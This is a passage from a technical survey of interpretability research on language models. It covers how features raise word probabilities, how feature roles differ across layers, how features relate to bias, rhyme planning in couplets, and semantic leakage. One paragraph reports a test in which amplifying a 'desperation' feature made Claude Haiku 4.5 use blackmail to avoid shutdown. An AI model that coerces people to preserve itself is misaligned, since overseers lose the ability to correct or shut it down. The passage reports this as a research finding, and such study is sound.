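The wrong answers also suggest that many swaps were too weak. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original item, but the answer for the replacement often ranked higher than before. Doubling the strength made another 25 trials succeed. But a stronger swap is not necessarily a better test, for the same reason that the sixfold synonym swap is hard to interpret.

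The researchers offer two explanations for the failure with number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for those words. At least some numbers do have usable vectors. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to report how many characters a line of text contained, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The failure may therefore depend on what the model does with a number, for example whether it computed the number or read it in the prompt.

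Swaps are also harder when a concept spans several tokens, because the J-lens has no single vector for it. On a different set of 112 swaps, success fell sharply when the intermediate concept was longer than one token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built vectors for whole words from the model's average activation just before it would write each word. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these vectors changed the answer to a question about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the first tokens of the two names did not. But all the intermediate concepts in the 50 two-step prompts were single tokens, so length cannot explain why 30% of those swaps failed on the two larger models.

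Some of those failures may come from shortcuts like the direct path from Dallas to Austin. Swapping the intermediate concept doesn't change such a path, and if the path is strong enough, the model still gives the old answer. Most of the activation also lies outside the two directions that a swap changes, and this part may still contain enough information for later layers to recover the original object. Gurnee and colleagues' success rates therefore probably understate how often a model works through an intermediate concept, but they don't show by how much.

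## How features raise and lower the probability of words

After the "say Austin" features become active in the Dallas prompt, the model converts their activity into a probability for "Austin". The final scoring step computes each word's score with a dot product, so a feature's direct contribution to any word's score is easy to calculate. Features can also affect the output through later layers, and that effect is much harder to calculate.

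### The direct effect of a feature

After the last layer, the vector at the last position is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added to it. Suppose that one feature has activity $a$ and output direction $d$, and that the rest of the sum is $h_{\text{rest}}$. Without normalisation, the logit of word $w$ would be

$$z_w = u_w \cdot (h_{\text{rest}} + a\,d) = u_w \cdot h_{\text{rest}} + a\,(d \cdot u_w)$$

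where $u_w$ is the word's unembedding vector. The term $a\,(d \cdot u_w)$ is the feature's direct effect. It is positive if $d$ and $u_w$ point in similar directions, negative if they point in opposite ones, and zero if they are perpendicular. A feature with activity 3 and a dot product of 0.5 with a word raises that word's logit by 1.5.

Take three words with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and let a feature add 1.5 to the second.

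| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Probability after | 0.359 | 0.592 | 0.049 |

The odds of the second word against the first rise from 0.37 to 1.65, a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. The factor is the same whatever the words' starting probabilities, so a very unlikely word gains little probability. A word that starts at 0.1%, for example, reaches only about 0.45%. A feature that promotes a hundred related words therefore has a visible effect mainly on those that the rest of the context already makes plausible.

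Sampling temperature changes the size of the effect. Dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ turns the logit change of 1.5 into $1.5/T$, which multiplies the odds by $e^{1.5/T}$.

| Temperature | Second word before | Second word after | Factor in odds against the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.727 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.592 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.484 | 2.1 |

When software always picks the most probable word, its output changes only if the second word overtakes the first, which takes a push of more than 1. A push of 0.9 would raise the second word's probability from 0.245 to 0.444 without changing the output. Experimenters who record only whether the answer changed will miss such effects.

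Normalisation complicates the formula. In many recent models, this step divides the final vector by its root mean square, $r$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which one can absorb into $u_w$. The direct effect becomes

$$\frac{a\,(d \cdot u_w)}{r}$$

Because $r$ is the same for every word, researchers can ignore it when ranking the words a feature promotes. It does affect the size of the effect, however. Since $r$ depends on the whole vector, including the feature's own contribution, removing a feature rescales every logit as well as subtracting the feature's term. Attribution graphs avoid this rescaling by holding $r$ at its value on the original prompt, so that the contributions add up exactly.

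### Value vectors and "say X" features

Researchers began using the direct effect to study features in work on MLP neurons. A neuron's output weights, called its value vector, form a fixed direction, so researchers can list the words it promotes without running the model. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated the vector at each position as a distribution over the vocabulary that changes from layer to layer. They split each MLP layer's update into the contributions of single value vectors and found that these often promote a recognisable concept. They used this finding to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce almost 50% less toxic text. Together with the earlier work on MLP keys, these results suggested that a neuron links a pattern in the text to a group of words.

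A direction tends to promote words in groups because related words have partly similar unembedding vectors. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) makes this explicit by training a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors themselves. If each word's vector is approximately a sum of shared components $m_k$ with weights $s_{wk}$, then

$$d \cdot u_w \approx \sum_k s_{wk}\,(d \cdot m_k)$$

A feature that aligns with one component raises the score of every word that has a lot of that component. In one example, the logit lens gave "bug" a score 20.37 higher than "insect". The components that contributed most to the difference concerned software defects, though "bug" on its own could also have meant an insect.

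Dictionary features also promote groups of words with related meanings. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) lists the words that features in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promote. One feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "cold", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

Researchers often label a feature "say X" when its main effect is to promote a word or a category of words. The label describes the feature's output, not what activates it. The "say a capital" features from the Dallas prompt raise the scores of many cities, while the "say Austin" features mainly raise the score of "Austin".

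### Copying a word from the prompt

A fixed output direction cannot explain how a model continues a sequence it has never encountered. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use such a task in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. A prompt contains random words, including "all berry enlarged", and later repeats the same words, ending at "berry". The correct next word is "enlarged" only because it followed "berry" earlier in the prompt.

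Induction heads, which gather the possible labels in few-shot prompts, can solve this task in two steps. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using small models with only attention layers. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the previous position and copies information about its word, so the vector at "enlarged" records that "berry" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "berry" has a query that matches positions preceded by "berry". It attends to "enlarged" and copies that word's identity to the last position.

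If the head gives position $j$ an attention weight of $A_j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector it computes there, then its direct effect on word $w$ is

$$\frac{A_j\; u_w \cdot (W_O\, v_j)}{r}$$

For a head that copies, this is large when $w$ is the word at position $j$. The matrices are fixed, but the word they promote depends on where the head attends, so the same head can promote any word in the prompt. The matching step distinguishes an induction head from heads that favour any word already seen, regardless of what preceded it.

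### Lowering scores and confidence

Most directions have a negative dot product with some words, so a feature that promotes one group of words usually suppresses another. Lowering a competitor's logit can change the odds between two words as much as raising the word's own logit, but the two changes affect other words differently. In the three-word example, subtracting 1.5 from the first word's logit gives probabilities of 0.307, 0.506 and 0.186. The second word is again 1.65 times as likely as the first, but the third word's probability doubles, whereas raising the second word's logit nearly halved it.

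Features can also make words less likely by suppressing the features that promote them. The English quotation-mark features in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked largely this way. An attention head could do the reverse of copying and lower the score of a word it attends to, if the head's matrices turned that word into a vector pointing away from the word's unembedding vector. This might help a model avoid repeating itself.

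Normalisation allows a component to change the model's confidence without favouring any word. Suppose a component adds a vector that is nearly perpendicular to all the unembedding vectors. Its direct effect on every word is close to zero, but it lengthens the final vector and so increases $r$. If $r$ doubles, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of the first word falls from 0.665 to 0.506. Sampling at a temperature of 2 has the same effect. A list of the words that such a component promotes most would be misleading, because even the largest direct effects would be negligible.

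### Effects through later features

In the Dallas prompt, the Texas features influenced the answer by helping to activate the "say Austin" features. The formula for the direct effect leaves out influence of this kind. To include it, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, follow a small change in a feature through every later attention and MLP block. If $J^k$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how block $k$ responds to its input, the effect on word $w$ per unit of activity is

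$$u_w \cdot \left[\prod_{k} (I + J^k)\right] d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the product runs over the later blocks, and normalisation is again left out. With two later blocks, the product in brackets expands to

$$I + J^1 + J^2 + J^2 J^1$$

The term $I$ is the direct effect. The terms $J^1$ and $J^2$ describe what each block adds in response to the feature, and $J^2 J^1$ describes how the second block responds to what the first added. The logit lens keeps only $I$. Query Lens computes the derivatives on a reference input, while the J-lens averages the same kind of derivatives over many prompts and later positions.

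The extra terms can turn a feature's incoherent word list into a coherent one. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the logit lens gives a list that includes "Haram", "biologist" and pieces of words, while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation", "forests" and "WWF". To test such lists, Lee and colleagues steered with each feature on 100 neutral sentence beginnings and recorded the 25 words that rose most in rank. Query Lens predicted 15.2% of these words in GPT-2 Small, compared with 12.6% for the logit lens. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, the figures were 10.6% and 6.1%, and the gains were smaller in two models with more than a billion parameters. Indirect effects therefore matter, but even Query Lens missed at least 84% of the promoted words in all four models. One likely reason is that steering makes changes too large for a derivative to describe accurately.

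The effect of a feature also depends on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues removed the same dictionary feature in many different contexts and measured the change in all logits each time:

$$\Delta^{(c)} = z(\hat{h}^{(c)} \text{ without the feature}) - z(\hat{h}^{(c)})$$

Here $\hat{h}^{(c)}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation in context $c$. Using the reconstruction in both terms keeps the dictionary's error out of the comparison. In each of three dictionaries trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the changes for a single feature rarely all lay along one line. They would have if the feature always promoted the same words in the same proportions.

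Features for facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects that stayed within a few directions, though usually more than one, whereas features for operations on the prompt, such as copying, mostly had effects scattered over the vocabulary. This makes sense, since the word a copying feature should promote changes with every prompt. The two groups were selected by different methods, which may account for part of the contrast. A feature's direct effect still follows the fixed direction $d$, but for a feature in a middle layer this may be only a small part of the total effect, because later layers respond to the feature too.

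These indirect routes make it hard to choose where to intervene. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) applied trained lenses to a model's residual stream, attention and MLP components. They found that intervening on the components where a behaviour was most visible did not necessarily have the greatest effect. The most effective interventions were outside the attention heads that earlier lens studies had examined.

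### What changes in the last layers

The closer a layer is to the output, the fewer indirect ways it has to affect the model's predictions. Attention at later positions can still use what a middle layer adds at "Dallas". Only the scoring step uses what the final layer adds, so that layer's contribution can affect only the next token. Training therefore favors features in the last layers that promote particular words.

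Liu and Deng measured this shift from the weights alone. For each dictionary feature $i$, they computed two lists of word scores:

$$\text{input: } W_E\, w_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, \qquad \text{output: } W_U\,\text{norm}(w_{\text{dec}}^{(i)})$$

$w_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ is the direction that activates the feature, and $w_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. The input list therefore gives the tokens whose embeddings would activate the feature most, and the output list gives the tokens that the feature promotes directly. The next step was to count the features that had a coherent list, such as a list of different forms of one word.

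In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers had a coherent output list, but more than half of those in the final layer did. Coherent input lists were very common in the earliest layers and nearly absent after the first third of the network. For each kind of list, the researchers set the threshold for coherence at the median of one chosen layer. The shares depend on these thresholds, so the trend across layers is more informative than any single percentage. The output trend barely changed with stricter or looser thresholds.

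They also checked that the output lists predict real effects. Removing a feature with a coherent list changed the logit of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparable feature without a coherent list changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. These figures come from the prompts on which each feature was most active, so typical effects are probably smaller.

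The same shift appeared in the J-lens readout for the arithmetic prompt, where the answer overtook the intermediate results only in the final layers, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where language-specific features took over from shared ones near the end. Words in a middle-layer readout should be interpreted more cautiously. *Sparse Readout Prism* warns that the text used to fit a lens can influence which words it displays. This is another reason not to treat English words in a readout as proof that the model is computing in English.

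### Detecting and promoting are different jobs

A feature that responds to a word need not promote it. After "primary", for example, the next word is more likely to be "school" than "primary" again. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 100 random features per layer, they applied the logit lens to the feature's output direction and kept the top 20 words, a list they call $\ell$. The input score is the share of these words among the tokens that activate the feature most:

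$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

where $T$ contains the most strongly activating token from each of at least 20 sentences. For the output score, they greatly increased the feature's activity after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the word from $\ell$ that then ranked highest in the model's prediction. If this word has rank $\rho$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary $V$, then

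$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\rho}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

With a large vocabulary, the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any word near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the best word on the list.

Features with high input scores are input-side features, and those with high output scores are output-side features. Few of the sampled features scored high on both. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. This pattern reversed from about two thirds of the way through. Features between these two regions often scored low on both, so they may mainly take part in intermediate steps.

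One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers steered with it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. The few features that scored high on both often promoted words that commonly appear with their top word. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

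Selecting features by output score made steering more successful. Generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 when only the highest-scoring features were used. Removing the same number of features at random had no such effect. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both use the list $\ell$.

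AxBench, a benchmark that also grades whether steered text is fluent and follows instructions, is a more independent test. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the average steering grade rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had published. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07.

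The input score, as defined, may not work for other models. It compares the words that activate a feature with the words the feature promotes according to the unembedding matrix. This works in early layers of Gemma 2 partly because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, and researchers can infer little about the words an early feature detects from its output direction. *Query Lens* avoids this problem by tracing the activating direction back to the embeddings. In GPT-2 Small, the resulting list contained 39% of the tokens that activated a feature most but only 2% of the words that steering promoted, so researchers who know what activates a feature may still know very little about which words it promotes.

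This matters because researchers usually label a feature based on the texts that activate it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had a language model write descriptions from three kinds of evidence: activating texts, the words a feature promotes or suppresses according to the logit lens, and the words whose scores change when researchers amplify the feature. To test the descriptions, they asked the same model which of three sets of steered texts matched each one. Descriptions based on outputs did better on this test, while those based on activating texts usually better predicted which inputs activate the feature. Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence were the most accurate overall.

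One of their features shows why a description needs to cover both the inputs that activate a feature and the words it promotes. The feature was active in texts about business and competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a manual comparison of 100 features, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41 features, covered complementary aspects for 23, and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the output description was more general. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the two may agree less often for features in general.

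The two roles are not completely separate, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined "dead" features, which no text in a large dataset had activated. They created prompts from the words that these features promote or suppress, and at least one prompt activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of the dead MLP features. They tried well over a thousand prompts per feature, so an occasional activation is less surprising.

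### Two features for "green"

The words a feature promotes may not show what it does on a given prompt. In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two features in similar middle layers became active at the same token. Both responded to "green" and promoted words for green, so the usual descriptions didn't indicate which one caused the answer. When the researchers inhibited one, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other left it unchanged.

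The two features were connected to different later features. The one that mattered for grass was connected to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, which specify colours as numbers, so it seemed likely to matter when the model was asked for a hex code. When asked for the hex value of green, the model normally answered 00FF00, but with the second feature inhibited it answered 0000FF, the code for blue.

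A result from *Query Lens* may explain how such similar features behave so differently. Lee and colleagues found signs that each later layer in GPT-2 Small uses its own small part of a feature's direction. Two directions could then have almost the same dot products with the unembedding vectors but differ in the part that a particular later layer uses. The hex feature might still contribute slightly to "Green" in the grass prompt, since a feature can lower a word's probability without changing the top answer.

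To find out whether connections help in other cases, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to have this effect and scored the position of the right one as

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

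A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating texts alone, the rankings were barely better than chance, and adding the list of promoted words hardly helped. Adding information about later features helped more, although the right feature was still often far from the top. The researchers repeated each ranking with the features in different orders, but ten groups are too few to measure the improvement reliably. They also chose the groups because their features looked alike, which makes the usual descriptions seem less useful than they would be for a random set of features.

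The difference between mentioning something and acting on it can also affect whether a model behaves harmfully. In the same work, several features of Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to represent desperation. The researchers strengthened each one in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature made the model use blackmail, and it was the only one whose later connections suggested acting out of desperation rather than discussing it.

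### Recognising a group and stereotyping it

If detecting and promoting depend on different features, it might be possible to stop a model from using a piece of information in the wrong place without deleting the information. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this with gender and race in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to attach a demographic label to each. For names, they measured how often the label matched the one in their dataset. For professions, where no label is correct, they measured how far the model's labels $P$ departed from an even distribution $R$ over the categories $c$:

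$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

The researchers selected features in two ways, by attribution and by correlation. Attribution estimates how much a feature changes the probability of the word the model writes, so it should favour output-side features. Correlation measures how closely a feature's activity follows the demographic group, so it should favour input-side features. The researchers took up to 100 features per layer and set their activity to zero.

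Removing the attribution features for gender and names reduced stereotyped labels for professions by 6.1% and slightly improved the labelling of names. For race, the same method reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Removing the correlation features for race and professions instead lowered accuracy by 14.5% and hardly reduced stereotyping, as expected if those features mainly help the model recognise the group. Many of the attribution features responded to formal or technical language rather than explicit mentions of a group, so the stereotypes seem to depend partly on such indirect cues.

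When the model had to choose an education level for each profession, the pattern reversed. Removing attribution features increased the bias, measured against US employment statistics, by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for most professions. Removing correlation features reduced the bias by 30.7%. Removing output-side features is therefore not always the right way to reduce bias.

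Shan and Mueller conclude that recognition and stereotyping have independent mechanisms, but they also describe race bias as "deeply entangled" with recognition. Removing only the features that both methods had selected could raise race bias by more than 95%. Removing race attribution features reduced bias for engineers but increased it for janitors. Because the model always wrote its most probable token, name recognition could have weakened without lowering measured accuracy. Their experiments show that stereotyped output can decrease while most recognition survives, which supports partial separation of the two but not full independence.

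## How features guide a text over many words

"Austin" is a single token, but most replies run to many, and the model computes each token's probabilities separately. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A feature of the prompt can affect many of these factors directly, because later positions can attend to the position that holds it. It can also change one early word, which then becomes part of the input for every later factor.

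### Stored features and emitted words

The vectors at the prompt's positions stay the same while the model writes, because no position can attend to a later one. A feature at "Dallas" is therefore still available a hundred words later, but it affects a word only if an attention head reads it. The model can also compute a similar feature from the words it has written.

A feature's small effect on word choice adds up if it acts at every position. Suppose that each word of a 20-word reply independently has a 2% chance of being about the sea, and that a feature adds 0.5 to the logits of all sea words. The chance per word rises to about 3.3%, and the chance of at least one sea word in the reply rises from 33% to 48%. Once a sea word appears, it is further evidence of the topic and can make another more likely.

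A bad early word also has lasting effects, since the model cannot change it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but often chose the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Language, topic and register persist easily because many words in a text indicate them. When a function vector made GPT-J continue a whole sentence in French, the first French word may have been enough to keep the rest French. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether continuing in a language depends on the J-lens vector for that language's name. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens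 of a question about the passage. The model then called the language French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The swap left the passage's own tokens unchanged, so the model could still detect Spanish from them at later positions.

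A feature can also persist without affecting the text, or affect it only where it is relevant. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the J-lens readout in several layers, although the model copied the sentence as usual. They also told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model did not mention lightning until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought.

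### A rhyme at the line break

Rhyme is a good test of whether features concern words further ahead, because the first line of a couplet restricts how the second line ends but hardly restricts how it begins. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for the rhyming sound at "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. These fed into "say rabbit" features just before the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that rhymed and fit only when it reached the end of the line.

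The rabbit features also influenced the words in between. In the graph for "like", they promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model restructured the line to suit the other candidate, "habit", and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

To find out where these features matter, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. Only the change at the line break affected the final word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, which may explain why suppressing them elsewhere did nothing. But "green" could have had an effect wherever it was added, so the fact that adding it elsewhere had no effect is stronger evidence that the line break matters.

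Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, the green feature produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". "Green" does not rhyme with "delight", so the injected feature could override the rhyme. One of the successes they show for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. The test shows that a feature at the line break can control how a line ends, but the researchers found the model using such features on its own in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their dictionary may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

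The J-lens gave a similar result for another couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," the readout at the start of the second line contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the model chose "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "morning light", so the "fight" vector had influenced a word before the rhyme. But this is only one couplet, and because they made the swap at every token position, the experiment does not show that the influence came from the line break.

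### Planning or breadcrumbs

Activations can contain information about a future word even if the model did not compute it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis: the features that best predict the present token are also the ones that help later. The alternative is pre-caching, the storing of features for use at later positions. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which they blocked pre-caching. The difference in error,

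$$\text{myopia gap} = L_{\text{myopic}} - L_{\text{ordinary}},$$

measures how much a model gains from pre-caching.

They first built an artificial task in which the answer sometimes required the sum of the sines of ten earlier numbers. An ordinary model can compute each sine when the number arrives and add them up later, but a myopic model isn't trained to compute any of them in advance. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the ordinary model's normalised error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. This shows that transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. On ordinary text, the gap was small for models the size of GPT-2 but noticeable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. However, Rofin and colleagues found a large increase in error when they blocked pre-caching in small models trained on children's stories,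 so the gap probably depends on the data and training setup as well as on size.

Rofin and colleagues also trained linear readouts to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the activations of Gemma 2. These readouts relied less on features that mainly help later predictions than on features that help with the very next token. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the evidence comes from general text, where neighbouring predictions often depend on the same information. At the line break in the carrot couplet, the next word is "His", which a feature for "rabbit" does little to predict, so breadcrumbs explain the rabbit features less well than they explain look-ahead in general.

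Pre-caching is not enough for planning either, since a model can store the sound of a rhyme without choosing a word or shaping the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation must cause a particular later word or concept (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to that word or concept (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature at "Texas" might cause the last word, but the model would probably write "is" without it, so this would be forward planning only.

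### Tests in open models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters plan a rhyme at the line break. Probes could recover the upcoming rhyme from the activations there, and in the largest model of each family they did this clearly better than probes at the next position. The researchers then took pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the residual stream at one position, in all layers, from one prompt to the other and counted how many second lines took the rhyme of the prompt it came from.

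| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching at the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7% of cases. Only Gemma 3 27B used the information there, even though the probes had found it in other models too. Patching that model one layer at a time showed that the rhyme depended on the rhyme word in the early layers and on the line break from around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads moved most of the information between the two positions. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between models is very large.

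In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with the average difference between the activations for two rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ick" and words ending in "-ain". Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

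Maar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that planning is universal, because steering also changed the words before the rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but steering it towards "-ain" made "sun and rain" more likely than "every trick". To test whether these earlier words help produce the rhyme, they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words in the second line helped produce it even without the first line.

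The model could produce these results without choosing its ending at the line break, if it used the rhyme word whenever that word became relevant to the next phrase. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but contribute much only at certain positions, usually towards the end. Patching these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets the researchers examined. Whether using the rhyme word this way counts as planning depends partly on the definition of planning.

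Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in Qwen3 models. Near the end of a couplet's second line, features for "near end of line" make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound are stored. When these sound features were steered towards a different rhyme, the larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The researchers then gave the model either the original second line or the steered one, without its last word, and kept steering. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with both, so the steered words had apparently not prepared for it. This test is stricter than the one by Maar and colleagues, which only checks whether the words favour the rhyme at all, but it could miss weak preparation because the steering already pushes the model towards the new rhyme. In a small minority of couplets,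 the model did have features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night".

In small models, a feature at the line break can promote a word immediately without changing the rhyme at the end of the line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a feature for "around" or another rhyme word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, so they may differ from the planned-word features in Claude. For this reason, he also copied the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in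 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Jacopin suggests that planning at the line break may need a larger model, but Llama 3.1 70B showed no such effect, so size alone is not enough.

Planning one word ahead seems easier than planning further ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the noun that helped Qwen3 14B choose "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but multiplying the activity of their noun features by five made "an" much more likely. Most of this effect passed through other features instead of going directly from the noun features to the article, so it is unlikely to occur simply because "accountant" and "an" have similar output directions.

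How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars and on finding paths. For the grammars, the internal computation before each output mainly related to the next few tokens, but for paths it contained information about tokens much further ahead. Specific planned words are harder to look for in tasks other than poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched the dictionaries of small models for features that would suit its test in code and cooking, but only rhymes had groups of features that were distinct enough.

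## When irrelevant or misleading cues change the output

A model can also use parts of the prompt that have no bearing on the answer. For example, if a user writes that a man likes yellow and then asks what his job is, the word "yellow" can raise the scores of jobs that involve yellow things. This influence is hard to distinguish from the ordinary use of context, because earlier words must affect later ones for a text to be coherent. Researchers therefore need a standard for what the model should have written. Some ask questions with known answers, while others compare the output with that for a control prompt without the cue.

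### Semantic leakage

When Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* they call this semantic leakage, in which the meaning of words in the prompt unduly influences the output, making it more closely related to those words than one would expect in natural text. In another example, the prompt said a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, and the model continued the story with an injured ankle. The literal meaning of "feet" influenced the output even though the idiom does not use that meaning.

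To measure leakage, the researchers pair each prompt with a control that leaves out the concept, here "He works as a". A separate language model rates how similar each of the two outputs is to the concept "yellow". If $s_{\text{test}}$ is the similarity for the prompt with the concept and $s_{\text{control}}$ the similarity for the control, the pair scores

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{control}} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{control}} \\ 0 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} < s_{\text{control}} \end{cases}$$

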